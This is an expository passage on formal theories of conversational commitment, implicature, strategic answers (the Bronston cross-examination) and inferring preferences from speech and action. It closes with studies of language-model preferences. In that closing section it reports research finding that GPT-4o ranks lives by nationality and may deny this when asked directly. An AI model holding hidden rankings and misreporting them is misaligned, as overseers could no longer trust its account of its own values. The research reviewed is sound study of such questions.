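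Representing this quarrel requires commitments about commitments. By refusing, the companion commits himself to the claim that the first speaker made a request. Venant and Asher treat the remark about beer as ambiguous between a plain statement and a statement with a request. In their simpler system, everyone registers every move perfectly, so once the first speaker denies making the request, the companion is committed to the first speaker's both having made it and not having made it. This seems wrong, since the companion has only stuck to his interpretation. Venant and Asher develop a second system partly to deal with such disputes.

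Whether the first speaker committed himself depends on whether people are committed to what they merely imply. In *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018) tested how far hearers hold a speaker responsible when something he implied turns out to be false. In one of their stories, the participant supervises a design team and asks why the projector is missing from the conference room. Adam answers that Louis removed it and that it is at the central office. Joe answers only that Louis gave a presentation at the central office yesterday, which implies the same thing. In fact, the projector was misplaced and Louis had used another one. The participant then decides whether Adam or Joe should get a demeaning project, as a measure of punishment, and which of them to ask for advice about kindergartens, as a measure of trust.

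Other participants compared different pairs of speakers. A *presupposing* speaker said, "It was Louis who removed the projector," which takes for granted that somebody removed it.

| Speakers compared | Participants | Trust | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and unconfident | 37 | 84% trusted the unconfident one | 73% punished the confident one |
| Saying and implying | 41 | 73% trusted the one who implied it | 63% punished the one who said it |
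| Presupposing and implying | 39 | 77% trusted the one who implied it | 51% punished the one who implied it |
| Saying and presupposing | 43 | 58% trusted the one who presupposed it | 49% punished the one who presupposed it |

The differences in trust are statistically significant in the first three rows, but the difference in punishment is significant only in the first. When Mazzarella and colleagues repeated the comparison between saying and implying with 50 participants, 70% trusted the speaker who had implied the message, and punishment was split evenly. Another 151 people compared saying with presupposing, and they were equally likely to choose either speaker, both for trust and for punishment.

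These results suggest that a speaker loses less trust by implying a falsehood than by stating it. Participants had to choose between two speakers, and nobody measured how much trust each had lost, so the speaker who implied the falsehood may also have lost some trust. Louis really did give a presentation, so Joe's statement was true and Adam's was false, and participants may instead have trusted Joe because he got a fact right. Mazzarella and colleagues analysed only participants who agreed that the speaker had meant the implied message, which rules out simple misunderstanding but reduced the first experiment from 291 people to 160.

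*Commitment and communication* (Bonalumi and colleagues, 2020) reports three studies of promises in which people held speakers to what they meant as well as to what they literally said. The strength of the commitment depended heavily on how much the message mattered to the hearer, when both speaker and hearer knew how much it mattered. If Ann asks Ben whether he can drive her to the airport and he answers that his car is free on Friday, she may reasonably treat this as a promise, especially if he knows she has no other way to get there.

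Both sets of results can be right, because Mazzarella and colleagues asked whom people would trust after a false report, whereas the other studies concerned promises, where the hearer may already have made plans. Hall and Mazzarella (2023) also mention the view that implying something can commit a speaker as much as saying it, but that an audience can more easily tell what she is committed to when she says it outright. On that view, the professor and the man without beer may be just as committed to what they implied as if they had said it, though their commitment is harder to prove.

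The operator P does not represent these differences in strength, because a speaker is either committed to something or not. A modeller could attach a degree to each commitment, as Casali and colleagues do for desires and intentions. The modeller would then have to decide whether a low degree means that the speaker has promised less or that the hearers are less sure what the speaker promised.

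## Predicting what an agent will say

Grice held that people in conversation normally cooperate. They tell the truth, say as much as the other person needs, and help with the goals that the other person reveals. Asher and Lascarides express this with default rules. Besides Sincerity and Competence, these include *Quantity*, under which speakers normally say as much as their goals in the conversation require, and *Strong Cooperativity*, under which a hearer normally adopts any intention a speaker openly shows.

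These rules also explain implicatures. Suppose a head teacher asks whether all the students passed, and a colleague answers, "Some passed." By asking, she shows that she wants to know, so by Strong Cooperativity he wants her to know too. He would have told her more by saying, "All passed." If he is being helpful, only Sincerity can have stopped him from saying it, so he does not believe that all passed. If she also assumes he has seen the results, she can conclude that some students failed.

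In a game of Settlers, Dave understands that an opponent wants clay but refuses to trade his only clay, so Strong Cooperativity fails for him. The rule is a default, so one refusal does not refute it, but the modeller has to treat Dave as an exception without being able to explain why he is one. Cat gave William the wheat he had asked for, even though they were competing to win. A theory of what people say should predict both Dave's refusal and Cat's cooperation.

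### Choosing words like any other action

Asher and Lascarides replace Grice's assumption with the principle that people say whatever maximises their expected utility. On this view, speakers are truthful and helpful when their preferences and beliefs give them reason to be.

Suppose Dave values his clay at 4 and a sheep at 2. He will refuse to trade the clay for a sheep, but he can refuse honestly or claim to have no clay. The lie would hide his hand, which we can value at 1. If the others catch him, they will trust him less in later trades, which we can count as a loss of 4. If the probability of being caught is q, lying is worth 1 − 4q more than honesty, so it is the better choice only if q is below 0.25. If he plans to build with the clay on his next turn, he will probably be caught, so he does better to admit that he has it. The player who denied having clay when she had two may have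 thought the others were not paying attention.

What an agent says also depends on how it expects the listener to respond. Asher and Lascarides give a small game in which one player can ask a question and the other can answer it indirectly or respond in some other way. An indirect answer is worth 1 to each player. Any other response is worth 0 to the asker and −1 to the responder, and if nobody asks, both get 0. We can solve the game by starting from the last move. The responder will answer indirectly because she prefers 1 to −1. The asker can foresee this, so he asks, since he prefers 1 to 0. Neither player has to adopt the other's goals for this to happen.

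### From shared preferences to sincerity

If utterances are ordinary actions, Grice's rules should follow from suitable preferences. The 2012 paper by Asher and Lascarides tries to prove this for conversations that it calls *Grice Cooperative*, which meet two conditions:

1. Speech acts normally have their conventional purpose. For example, people normally ask a question because they want a true answer.
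2. The participants' preferences normally align. If one of them prefers ψ to ¬ψ in certain circumstances, so do the others.

The proof also uses the rule that, whether or not a conversation is cooperative, someone who asserts φ is normally committed to intending that the hearer believe φ.

Suppose Ann and Ben want to have dinner together, and Ben tells her that the restaurant has no parking. Let φ be "there is no parking", and let the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for Ben and Ann. P is the operator for public commitment.

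1. Ben asserts φ, so he is publicly committed to intending that Ann believe it: P₁I₁B₂φ.
2. By the first condition, he really has this intention. Since intentions normally reveal preferences, he prefers that she believe φ: B₂φ ≻₁ ¬B₂φ.
3. Their preferences align, so Ann prefers to believe φ as well: B₂φ ≻₂ ¬B₂φ.
4. Anyone who prefers to believe φ also prefers φ to be true, so φ ≻₂ ¬φ.
5. By alignment again, φ ≻₁ ¬φ.
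6. Now suppose that Ben does not believe φ. People prefer the beliefs they have, so he prefers not to believe it. Anyone who prefers not to believe φ does not prefer φ to be true, which contradicts step 5. Ben therefore believes φ.

Sincerity is therefore a default in cooperative conversations. Asher and Lascarides derive Competence from the effort of listening. Ann would not have bothered to ask Ben about parking unless she trusted him, so if she asked, she normally believes his answer.

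Cooperativity comes next. Suppose Ben announces that he intends the two of them to take the bus.

1. By Sincerity, he believes that he intends this. Agents are right about their own intentions, so he does intend it.
2. Taking the bus is then normally part of the best outcomes that his beliefs allow.
3. Ann shares his preferences and, by Competence, normally comes to share his beliefs. Taking the bus is therefore part of her best outcomes too.
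4. Agents normally intend whatever holds in all their best outcomes, so Ann intends to take the bus.

The third step fails if Ann knows something Ben does not. She may then reject his plan even though they share the same preferences, as B did when A proposed driving to Chop Chop.

Asher and Lascarides later also argue for the converse. If people normally follow these rules, their publicly declared preferences normally align, provided they prefer only things they believe possible. In the simplest case, Ben declares a preference and so normally intends to satisfy it. Ann adopts his intention, and her intention normally reveals a matching preference.

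### Wanting to believe and wanting it to be true

The fourth step in the proof of Sincerity is the doubtful one. Asher and Lascarides assume it without argument, and the criticism here is not theirs. In the restaurant example, the fourth step implies that Ann prefers there to be no parking, and the fifth implies that Ben does too, but both would like to park.

The problem is clearer in the case of Clara, who has had a medical test and wants to know the result. If she is ill, she prefers to believe that she is ill, because then she can get treatment, but she does not prefer to be ill.

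Someone could defend the premise by pointing out that Clara's preference is conditional, since she wants to believe that she is ill only if she is. If her beliefs are normally accurate, she is ill in most situations where she believes she is, and she would rather avoid those situations. She would then have no unconditional preference for the belief, so she would not be a counterexample. But the proof would then fail earlier, at the second step, which treats her doctor's preference as unconditional. When he tells her that she is ill, he wants her to believe it only because he thinks it is true, so his preference is conditional too.

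The 2013 version of the proof makes the premise an equivalence, so it also assumes that anyone who prefers φ to be true prefers to believe it. This direction has exceptions too, since someone who loves surprise parties may hope that her friends are planning one but prefer not to believe that they are.

Step 6 adds the assumption that people prefer the beliefs they have. This is also questionable, since a widower who does not believe in an afterlife may wish that he did. A much worse problem is that if this assumption and the premise both held for everyone, people would prefer exactly what they believed, which contradicts Asher and Lascarides's own remark that preferences can be contrary to fact. For example, Clara does not believe during her meeting that she is skiing. If she prefers not to believe it, then by the premise she does not prefer skiing to not skiing. By the same reasoning, a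 patient who believes that she is ill prefers to be ill.

Most of the results depend on this proof. Sincerity about intentions and preferences follows from Sincerity about facts, and Cooperativity uses Sincerity about intentions in its first step. If Ann has other evidence of what Ben intends, such as the bus tickets in his hand, the remaining steps of Cooperativity still work. Competence does not depend on the proof, because it only concerns what Ann concludes once she thinks that Ben believes his answer.

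We can replace the premise with a weaker one, that both people want the hearer to have accurate beliefs about the subject. Ann asked about parking, so by the first condition she wants a true answer, and by the second Ben wants her to have one. If he thought there was parking, he would expect "There's no parking" to give her a false belief that neither of them wants, so he would not say it. If he is unsure, his choice depends on the stakes. Suppose a true belief is worth 1 to them, a false one is worth −9, and saying nothing is worth 0. If Ben thinks the probability that there is no parking is r, the expected value of saying so is r − 9(1 − r), so he will say it only if r is above 0.9.

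This argument does not require a preference for the bad news itself, but it applies to fewer conversations than the original. If Ann loves surprise parties and Ben is planning one for Saturday, he may tell her that he has to work that day. He is insincere because their preferences align perfectly.

### Bronston's bank account

Even a sound derivation of Grice's rules would cover only people whose preferences align, but hearers also draw implicatures from what opponents say. Asher and Lascarides take an example from a cross-examination discussed by Solan and Tiersma. A prosecutor asks a man named Bronston whether he has any Swiss bank accounts, and when he says no, asks whether he has ever had one. Bronston replies that "the company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich". The reply is true, but it suggests that Bronston never had a Swiss account himself, although he did.

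Grice's rules cannot explain this implicature if the prosecutor already believes that Bronston had an account. He will then think that Bronston knows it too, so he cannot apply Sincerity or Competence to a denial. He will also conclude that Bronston has not adopted his goal of getting a true answer. Without Strong Cooperativity, he should learn no more about the question from the reply than from "I'm six feet tall". Yet he took the reply as a denial, as most people would.

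Asher and Lascarides use a default rule about conversational coherence: if someone's words follow a question and could answer it indirectly, they normally do. The rule does not mention the speaker's goals. It explains why a jealous man who asks his girlfriend whether she has been seeing her ex, Valentino, takes "Valentino has mononucleosis" as a no. He may not believe her, but he can be angry later if he finds out that she has been seeing Valentino. A rule that replies are normally relevant would be too weak to explain why he takes her reply as an answer, because a comment on the question would also be relevant.

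Asher and Lascarides use a game to model the further question of whether the prosecutor should treat the denial as one of Bronston's public commitments. The prosecutor is sure that there was an account but does not know what kind of witness he faces. One kind wants to mislead the prosecutor about what the witness is saying, by giving a reply that sounds like a denial and disowning it later. The other kind does not, and if he gives a reply that sounds like a denial, he means to deny having had an account, even though the denial is false. Each cell of the table gives the prosecutor's payoff first, then Bronston's.

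| Bronston's reply | How the prosecutor reads it | If Bronston wants to mislead | If he does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company had an account | As a denial | −2, 1 | 2, −1 |
| The company had an account | Not as an answer | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |
| "I refuse to answer" | Not as an answer | 0, −2 | 0, −1 |

The prosecutor does best if he gets a real denial on the record and worst if he relies on one that Bronston can disown.

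Let p be the chance that Bronston wants to mislead. Reading the company reply as a denial is worth −2p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 4p to the prosecutor on average, and not reading it as an answer is worth 0. Reading it as a denial is therefore better if p is below 0.5 and worse if p is above 0.5. For example, it is worth 0.8 when p is 0.3 and −0.4 when p is 0.6.

Asher and Lascarides argue that p starts below 0.5 because most witnesses have a reason to answer properly. Answering shows respect for the questioner and makes a good impression on the judge and jury. With p below 0.5, a Bronston who wants to mislead does best by mentioning the company. (The paper's text gives his payoffs from the two replies as 2 and 0, while its diagram gives 1 and −2, but he prefers the company reply either way.) The other kind of witness gets −1 from both replies and may choose either, so the reply does not show which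 kind Bronston is.

### The "no" that he did not say

The prosecutor's reasoning so far is correct, but the game leaves out one of Bronston's options, a plain "no". That answer gives the prosecutor a payoff of 2 whether or not Bronston wants to mislead. It gives Bronston −3 if he wants to mislead, because he cannot disown it, and −1 if he does not.

Adding this option changes p, because the prosecutor must now consider that Bronston did not use it. Suppose 100 witnesses are in Bronston's position and 30 of them want to mislead. None of these 30 would say "no", but 50 of the other 70 would. That leaves 50 witnesses who do not say "no", 30 of whom want to mislead, so p rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The value of reading the company reply as a denial falls from 0.8 to −0.4, so the prosecutor should stop reading it that way.

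The result depends on how often the second kind of witness would say "no". Asher and Lascarides argue that he would favour "no" because it is certain to put his answer on the record, while the prosecutor might not accept the company reply as an answer. That is plausible, but the payoffs do not reflect it, since he gets −1 whatever he says. If only 30 of the 70 would have said "no", p rises to 30/70, or about 0.43, and reading the reply as a denial is still worth about 0.29. The prosecutor therefore needs to know how straightforward witnesses usually talk.

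### When an implicature is safe

Asher and Lascarides call an implicature *safe* if a hearer can reliably treat it as part of the public record. To test this, the hearer adds to the game at least one utterance that strictly entails the implied content. He keeps the same players and existing payoffs, and updates his probabilities only to reflect that the speaker did not choose any added utterance. The implicature is safe if the hearer's best choice is still to interpret the speaker's words as implying that content.

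With p at 0.6, Bronston's implied denial fails the test. A listener could reasonably hear a denial, but Bronston could plausibly say later that he never made one. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction. It acknowledged that his reply was misleading but held that the prosecutor should have asked a follow-up question, which is also the right response under the model.

The hearer could have safely inferred a denial if Bronston had said, "*Only* my company had an account." The word "only" excludes some alternatives to the company, and the question was about Bronston himself, so once we connect the reply to the question, it follows that he had no account. "No" also depends on the question for its meaning, so a witness who wants to avoid a commitment gains nothing by saying "only my company" instead. The hearer therefore has no reason to be suspicious when the witness chooses that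 wording over "no".

An indirect answer can also be safe because it is more helpful than a direct one. Suppose a customer asks for two opera tickets in the dress circle, and the clerk offers her two together in the stalls, implying that there are none in the dress circle. The offer is more helpful than "no" because it tells the customer what she needs to know next, and both of them want her to buy tickets. Asher and Lascarides conclude that implicatures are normally safe when preferences align, so cooperative speakers can interpret each other without considering what else they might have said.

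Politeness is another innocent reason to imply something instead of saying it. In 2008 a reporter asked Cullen Sheehan, the spokesman for Senator Coleman, why the senator would not say whether someone else had bought him suits. Sheehan replied that the senator had reported every gift he had ever received, and when she objected that this was not her question, he repeated it. His reply implies a refusal to answer. Refusing outright would have been more confrontational, so the implied refusal is safe.

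Safety depends on what a speaker is committed to, whether or not it is true. If Bronston had said that only his company had an account, it would have been safe to record that he denied having a personal one, even though the denial would have been false.

### What happens after the reply

The game ends when the prosecutor interprets the reply, but real conversations go on. Asher, Paul and Venant (2016) point out in *Message Exchange Games in Strategic Contexts* that Bronston's payoffs depend on what comes next. If "reading the reply as a denial" means that the prosecutor believes it, Bronston has no reason to fear a perjury charge. If it means that the prosecutor holds him to a denial, he may face one, and how much this harms him depends on the evidence and on whether he can argue that he never denied anything.

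If a game ends when the hearer interprets an answer, his only reason to accept a misleading one is that he thinks the speaker is probably not misleading him. Asher and colleagues describe a man who asks a colleague to help him move on Thursday afternoon. The colleague replies that he has a very important meeting on Thursday, without saying that it is in the morning. The man may be almost certain that this is an excuse and still answer, "OK, too bad." If he asks directly whether his colleague is free in the afternoon, the colleague might admit it, but he might also take offence and lie. Suppose an admission is worth 2 to the man, a quarrel is worth −4, and dropping the subject is worth 0. He should ask only if the chance of an admission is above two thirds, however sure he is that his colleague is free.

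This weakens the case that the prosecutor must have thought p was low, since he could have had other reasons not to follow up on the reply. In court, though, a follow-up question does little social harm, so the advice to ask one still seems right.

The longer view also helps explain why Bronston answers at all. If a conversation between opponents has a known last move, the person who makes it has no reason to be helpful. The other can foresee this and has no reason to be helpful on the move before, and so on back to the first question, which nobody would bother to ask. Asher and colleagues therefore model conversations as games without a fixed end. They add a "Jury", a third party whom the speakers want to impress, such as the actual jury in court or the voters in a political debate. A witness who ignores a question risks making the Jury think he has something to hide.

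### Is some cooperation still necessary?

Chris Potts objects that Asher and Lascarides gave up Grice's assumption too quickly. In *Indirect answers and cooperation*, a commentary on their 2008 workshop paper, he argues that *linguistic* cooperation remains essential even when people's other preferences conflict. His main examples are indirect answers to direct questions. Bronston wants the prosecutor to fail, but his reply can mislead only because the prosecutor expects him to answer the question.

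The 2013 paper's distinction between rhetorical and Gricean cooperation can serve as a reply. *Rhetorical* cooperation means making the kind of contribution a fully cooperative speaker would make, such as answering a question or returning a greeting. *Gricean* cooperation means sharing the other person's goals or, in the later definition, their preferences. Both require the more basic cooperation of using words with their conventional meanings. Asher and Lascarides argue that rhetorical and Gricean cooperation can each occur without the other.

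| Conversation | Basic | Rhetorical | Gricean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk offers seats in the stalls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bronston mentions his company | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sheehan repeats his statement | Yes | No | No |
| A friend objects that there is no parking | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row is debatable. Asher and Lascarides classify the objection as rhetorically uncooperative because the speaker rejects the plan to drive. But the speaker also explains what is wrong with the plan, as we would expect from a cooperative friend.

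If Potts's linguistic cooperation is the same as rhetorical cooperation, the two sides agree that Bronston cooperates in one way and not in another, but they can still disagree about why. One Gricean explanation is that a question gives the conversation a purpose that the other person shares, without sharing any of the questioner's further aims. Asher and Lascarides attribute a view like this to Mitchell Green. They object that the purpose is the questioner's and that an opponent may not share it, and the prosecutor had good reason to think that Bronston did not. They also deny that the courtroom oath supplies the missing cooperation. If swearing to tell "nothing but the truth" committed witnesses to everything they implied, the Supreme Court would have had no reason to overturn the conviction.

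A Gricean can answer that Bronston only has to *seem* to adopt the purpose. Johnson's *Cooperation with Multiple Audiences* defends Grice more generally, arguing that Grice's principle demands less than its critics think. But if seeming cooperative is enough, hearers cannot rely on Strong Cooperativity to work out what an opponent means. They need a rule that connects replies to questions whatever the speaker wants, and Asher and Lascarides's default provides one. Potts himself accepts part of this, arguing that a conversation's coherence and its participants' shared knowledge can explain much of what hearers add to the literal meaning.

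## Inferring preferences from words and actions

Ann leaves home without her umbrella. She may think that rain is unlikely, or she may expect rain and not mind getting wet. Suppose she rates the inconvenience of carrying the umbrella at 1, and rates how bad it would be to get wet on the same scale. She should leave the umbrella at home if the chance of rain, multiplied by her rating for getting wet, is less than 1. Both explanations meet this condition.

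| Explanation | Chance of rain, in her view | Cost of getting wet | Expected cost of leaving the umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks rain is unlikely | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| She does not mind getting wet | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

We can tell the two explanations apart by changing her belief and observing her next choice. If a forecast convinces her that the chance of rain is 0.9, the expected cost is 4.5 under the first explanation and 0.9 under the second, so she takes the umbrella only if the first is right. But this test assumes that she believes the forecast and chooses the option with the lower expected cost. If she might be forgetful or bad at weighing small risks, her choices fit many more explanations.

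### What behaviour cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without assuming anything about how rational the agent is. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a *policy* specifying what the agent does in every situation. The planner contains everything between what the agent values and what it does, including false beliefs, forgetfulness and biases. The observer sees only the policy, π = p(R).

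Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose that Ann takes her umbrella whenever the forecast is for rain and leaves it at home otherwise. Here are four explanations:

- She prefers to stay dry and is good at getting what she prefers.
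- She has no preferences and acts from habit.
- At each moment, she values only doing exactly what she does.
- She prefers to get wet and always chooses the option that serves this preference worst.

Watching her for longer would not help, because all four explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy and how its environment works.

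Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that choosing the simplest of these explanations would not give us the right one, even if some of the others seem absurd. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. To get from the first explanation to the fourth, we reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner reverse it back, which adds very little to the program. The second and third need only a description of Ann's policy and a few extra lines. A realistic explanation of a person also has to describe her biases. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would specify how strong this effect was for each person, and why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

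These arguments differ in strength. The first theorem does not depend on any assumption about simplicity. The claim about reversed rewards requires a programming language that can express a change of sign briefly. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation was the shortest, but there would be no independent reason to use it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that a realistic explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They support this informally, partly by pointing out that nobody has yet found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

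Someone who wants to help Ann could serve her badly if they are wrong about her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the resulting loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss. Ann's behaviour is compatible with every reward function, so the helper cannot rule this one out.

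Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, for example about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Savage's axioms are assumptions of this kind. People make such assumptions all the time, and they must share many of them, since they often agree about each other's motives. The result covers only evidence from behaviour. If we could examine how Ann's brain produces her decisions, we might have a reason to reject the fourth explanation, but we would still have to decide which of her brain states represented a preference.

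### From words to a partial ranking

Cadilhac (2013), in *Preference Extraction and Reasoning in Negotiation Dialogues*, points out that we can learn an agent's preferences only from what it says or its other actions. Speech is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. But words have conventional meanings, so a hearer can work out which preference a speaker has committed herself to before deciding whether she really has it.

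*Commitments to Preferences in Dialogue* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2011) gives rules for the first of these steps. The rules translate each part of a conversation into entries in a CP-net, the graph with preference tables that we used for the shared meal. For example, "I want fish" gives the entry fish ≻ not fish. Someone who wants fish and wine would most like to have both, and would rather have only one than neither.

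Many preferences depend on other preferences. Suppose a man says he wants to go to the mall to eat something. If a program stores "go to the mall" and "eat" as two separate goals, it may help him get to the mall even after someone has given him lunch. The rules make his preference for going to the mall depend on his preference for eating, so the net does not specify whether he wants to go if he does not want to eat.

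The wording of a sentence can also mislead. A speaker who offers "afternoons on Tuesday and Thursday" says "and", but she is proposing one meeting and either day would do. The rules therefore treat statements about when someone is free as offering a choice. If one person suggests meeting on the morning of the 25th and the other says, "No, I can't," the problem could be just the morning or the whole day, so the method waits for more information before inferring a preference.

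#### Wheat for wood

Cat, the Settlers player who answered William's request with an offer of wheat, wanted some of his surplus wood in return. In the notation of Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2013), in *Grounding Strategic Conversation*, an offer of wheat for wood gives a net with two entries:

- receive wood ≻ not receive wood
- if she receives wood: give wheat ≻ not give wheat

The graph has an arrow from the wood to the wheat. Cat's offer does not commit her to any preference about what to give if she gets no wood, so the net has no entry for that case.

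The net doesn't show whether Cat would rather have clay than wood, how much wheat she would give, or whether she would give more to a player who is further behind. It also doesn't show her reason, which matters if William makes a different offer. An offer of both clay and wood may interest her even more if she needs wood for a road, but it may not if she wants William to run out of wood.

Taken literally, the second entry wrongly implies that once Cat is getting wood, she would rather give wheat for it than get it for free. Our first description of Cat's offer avoided this problem by comparing giving wheat with giving a sheep. The error matters little when we predict trades, because opponents rarely give resources away, but someone who used the net to choose a gift for Cat would choose badly.

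Even the direction of an offer can be unclear. Cadilhac and colleagues give the example "anyone wheat for clay?", whose sender may want either wheat or clay. Only the rest of the conversation shows which of the two nets is right.

#### Do other people read the same preferences?

Cadilhac and colleagues developed their rules by studying 20 conversations from the Verbmobil corpus, in which people arrange meetings. They tested the rules on three other conversations, which contained 75 segments, most about a clause long. Three annotators who knew nothing about formal models of preference read a manual and marked which preferences each segment expressed and how these changed the earlier ones.

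| Judgement | Average agreement between the rules and the annotators | Average agreement among the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Which preferences a segment expresses | 75.6% | 77.9% |
| Whether it adds or updates a preference | 91% | 92.7% |
| Whether it corrects a preference | 85.7% | 81% |

The rules agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but the test was small. The agreement figures for corrections are all close to 71%, 86% or 100%, the values that five, six or seven cases out of seven would give. The figures in the first row are puzzling, because the overlaps for individual pairs in the paper's table average about 88% and 89%. Also, people had already marked how the segments of each conversation were related, and Cadilhac and colleagues had not yet written a program to apply the rules.

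The annotators had only the speakers' words as evidence of their preferences. In one conversation, a man suggests Monday after his colleague has ruled out Thursday and Friday. Cadilhac and colleagues remark that he may have preferred Friday. An annotator who writes "Monday" has correctly recorded his commitment, and the study measured whether people agree about such commitments.

### Predicting trades

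In the later paper, Cadilhac and colleagues tested such nets against players' actions by trying to predict, from chat messages in ten online games of Settlers, how each negotiation would end. With four players, the player whose turn it is can trade with any of three opponents. If each side gives one of the five resources and receives a different one, there are 20 possible exchanges with each opponent. Adding the possibility that nobody trades gives 3 × 20 + 1 = 61 outcomes.

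In one negotiation, a player called Rainbow asks for clay and three opponents refuse. Rainbow then asks for ore. Kittles has some and suggests "ore for wheat again?", and Rainbow agrees. The method goes through the messages in order:

1. Rainbow's first request adds a preference for receiving clay, and each refusal adds a preference for not giving any.
2. The request for ore adds a preference for receiving ore. The method then ignores the older request for clay from anyone if Rainbow can get ore.
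3. The counteroffer from Kittles adds a preference for giving ore and, given that, one for receiving wheat.
4. When Rainbow accepts, the method adds matching preferences to Rainbow's net.

The method then finds the best outcome in each player's net. It predicts a trade if two players' best outcomes describe the same exchange. Here it correctly predicts that Kittles gives ore to Rainbow in return for wheat.

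Cadilhac and colleagues compared the method with simpler ones. The best simpler method combined the latest offer with details from earlier offers and predicted a trade if anyone accepted. They ran both methods once with messages labelled by people and once with messages labelled by a program.

| Method | Accuracy with human labels | Accuracy with automatic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict no trade | 64.1% | 64.1% |
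| Combine the offers and look for an acceptance | 87.5% | 68.4% |
| Compare the players' CP-nets | 91.8% | 73.4% |

The nets do better partly because players sometimes trade without explicitly accepting an offer. For example, Joel asks for sheep or wheat and offers clay or ore. Jon replies that he has "a wheat for a clay", and they trade. Joel never says yes, but his net already contains a preference for this exchange.

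The accuracy figures overstate how well the fully automatic version works, since only 92 of the 254 negotiations ended in a trade. The method got the partners and resources right for 75 of those trades with human labels, but for only 34 with automatic labels. The program that labelled the messages often confused what a player wanted to give with what she wanted to receive.

### Declared preferences and real ones

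The nets in this study contain what Cadilhac and colleagues call "declared preferences". The method adds a preference to a player's net because she has publicly committed to it, then computes her best outcome as if she really had that preference. It applies the sincerity default without checking for exceptions.

This shortcut causes few errors when we only want to predict trades. With human labels, the method predicted 81 trades, and in 77 of these cases the players did trade, though twice with a different partner or different resources. Players therefore rarely backed out of deals they had declared. Bluffing about one's cards also causes few errors, because a player who falsely denies having clay will not trade clay in that negotiation, as the method predicts from her denial.

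This shortcut causes a problem when someone offers the same player three wheat for one clay. She might accept, but an opponent who has no clay can't. Their nets still have the same entry for not giving clay. To distinguish the two players, we need her actual preferences and beliefs, which we could estimate from her earlier trades or from the cards that other players saw her collect. This requires more evidence and more assumptions about how she plays than the shortcut does.

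### What language models say they prefer

Language models produce text, so most evidence about their preferences is text. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics. A model's *stated* preferences are the principles it gives in answer to general questions, and its *revealed* preferences are the pattern in its decisions about concrete cases. A stated preference is at most a public commitment, and a decision about an imaginary case may not be much more than that, because the decision has no consequences for the model.

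In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The outcomes came from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each comparison with the options swapped and combined the answers.

They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, each utility has an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is

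P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility 1 higher than y and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If no set of utilities predicts the answers well, the model has no consistent ranking.

Larger models had more consistent rankings. For the largest, fewer than 1% of the triples that Mazeika and colleagues sampled formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce cycles in 25% of triples. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its possible results as models became more capable. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

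This method measures a ranking that stays stable when the options change places. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". The low rate of cycles supports the claim that one ranking produces many of the answers, but it does not show that the ranking is a preference. A program that scored each sentence by how pleasant it sounds, and always chose the higher-scoring one, would have no cycles.

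Some of the rankings are disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and calculated that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They add that the model may deny this preference when asked directly. This looks like the case of the clay player, whose public commitment differs from her private attitude, so the ranking might seem to show what the model really thinks.

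But the problem of Ann's umbrella arises again. The question describes each option as an observation about the world and asks which "implied state of the world" the model prefers. From a report that people in some country have survived or died, the model may infer other things, such as a war or a disaster. Its answer then depends on those inferences as well as on how it values the lives. We would need to fix those beliefs, for example by describing the circumstances in full, before we could attribute the ranking to the model's values.

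Mazeika and colleagues ran one experiment in which beliefs matter explicitly. They used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points that lead to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. An agent with extrinsic preferences should value a starting point according to where it is likely to lead. The larger models' rankings fitted this pattern well when the probabilities were realistic and badly when they were not. This is some evidence that the models rank some things as means to an end. A stricter test would be to tell a model that the probabilities had changed and check whether its ranking changed with them.

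### What they choose

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared what three of Anthropic's Claude models said they liked with what they did in a simple virtual environment. The researchers first asked each model what it wanted to talk about, 100 times in each of three wordings. Another model extracted keywords from the answers.

The wording of the question made a large difference. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what it would *most* like to talk about or work on if it could select anything, the keyword "consciousness" came up 74 times. When the question included "complete freedom", it came up 49 times. When they only invited the model to talk about anything it liked, "consciousness" was not among the ten most frequent keywords, and "liminal" was the most frequent. Claude Sonnet 4's answers varied less, with 80, 79 and 25 mentions of consciousness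 for the same three wordings. Tagliabue and Dung point out that asking what someone likes differs from asking what she likes most, so some of the variation is legitimate. The drop from 74 to 49 is harder to explain this way, because both questions ask what the model would like most.

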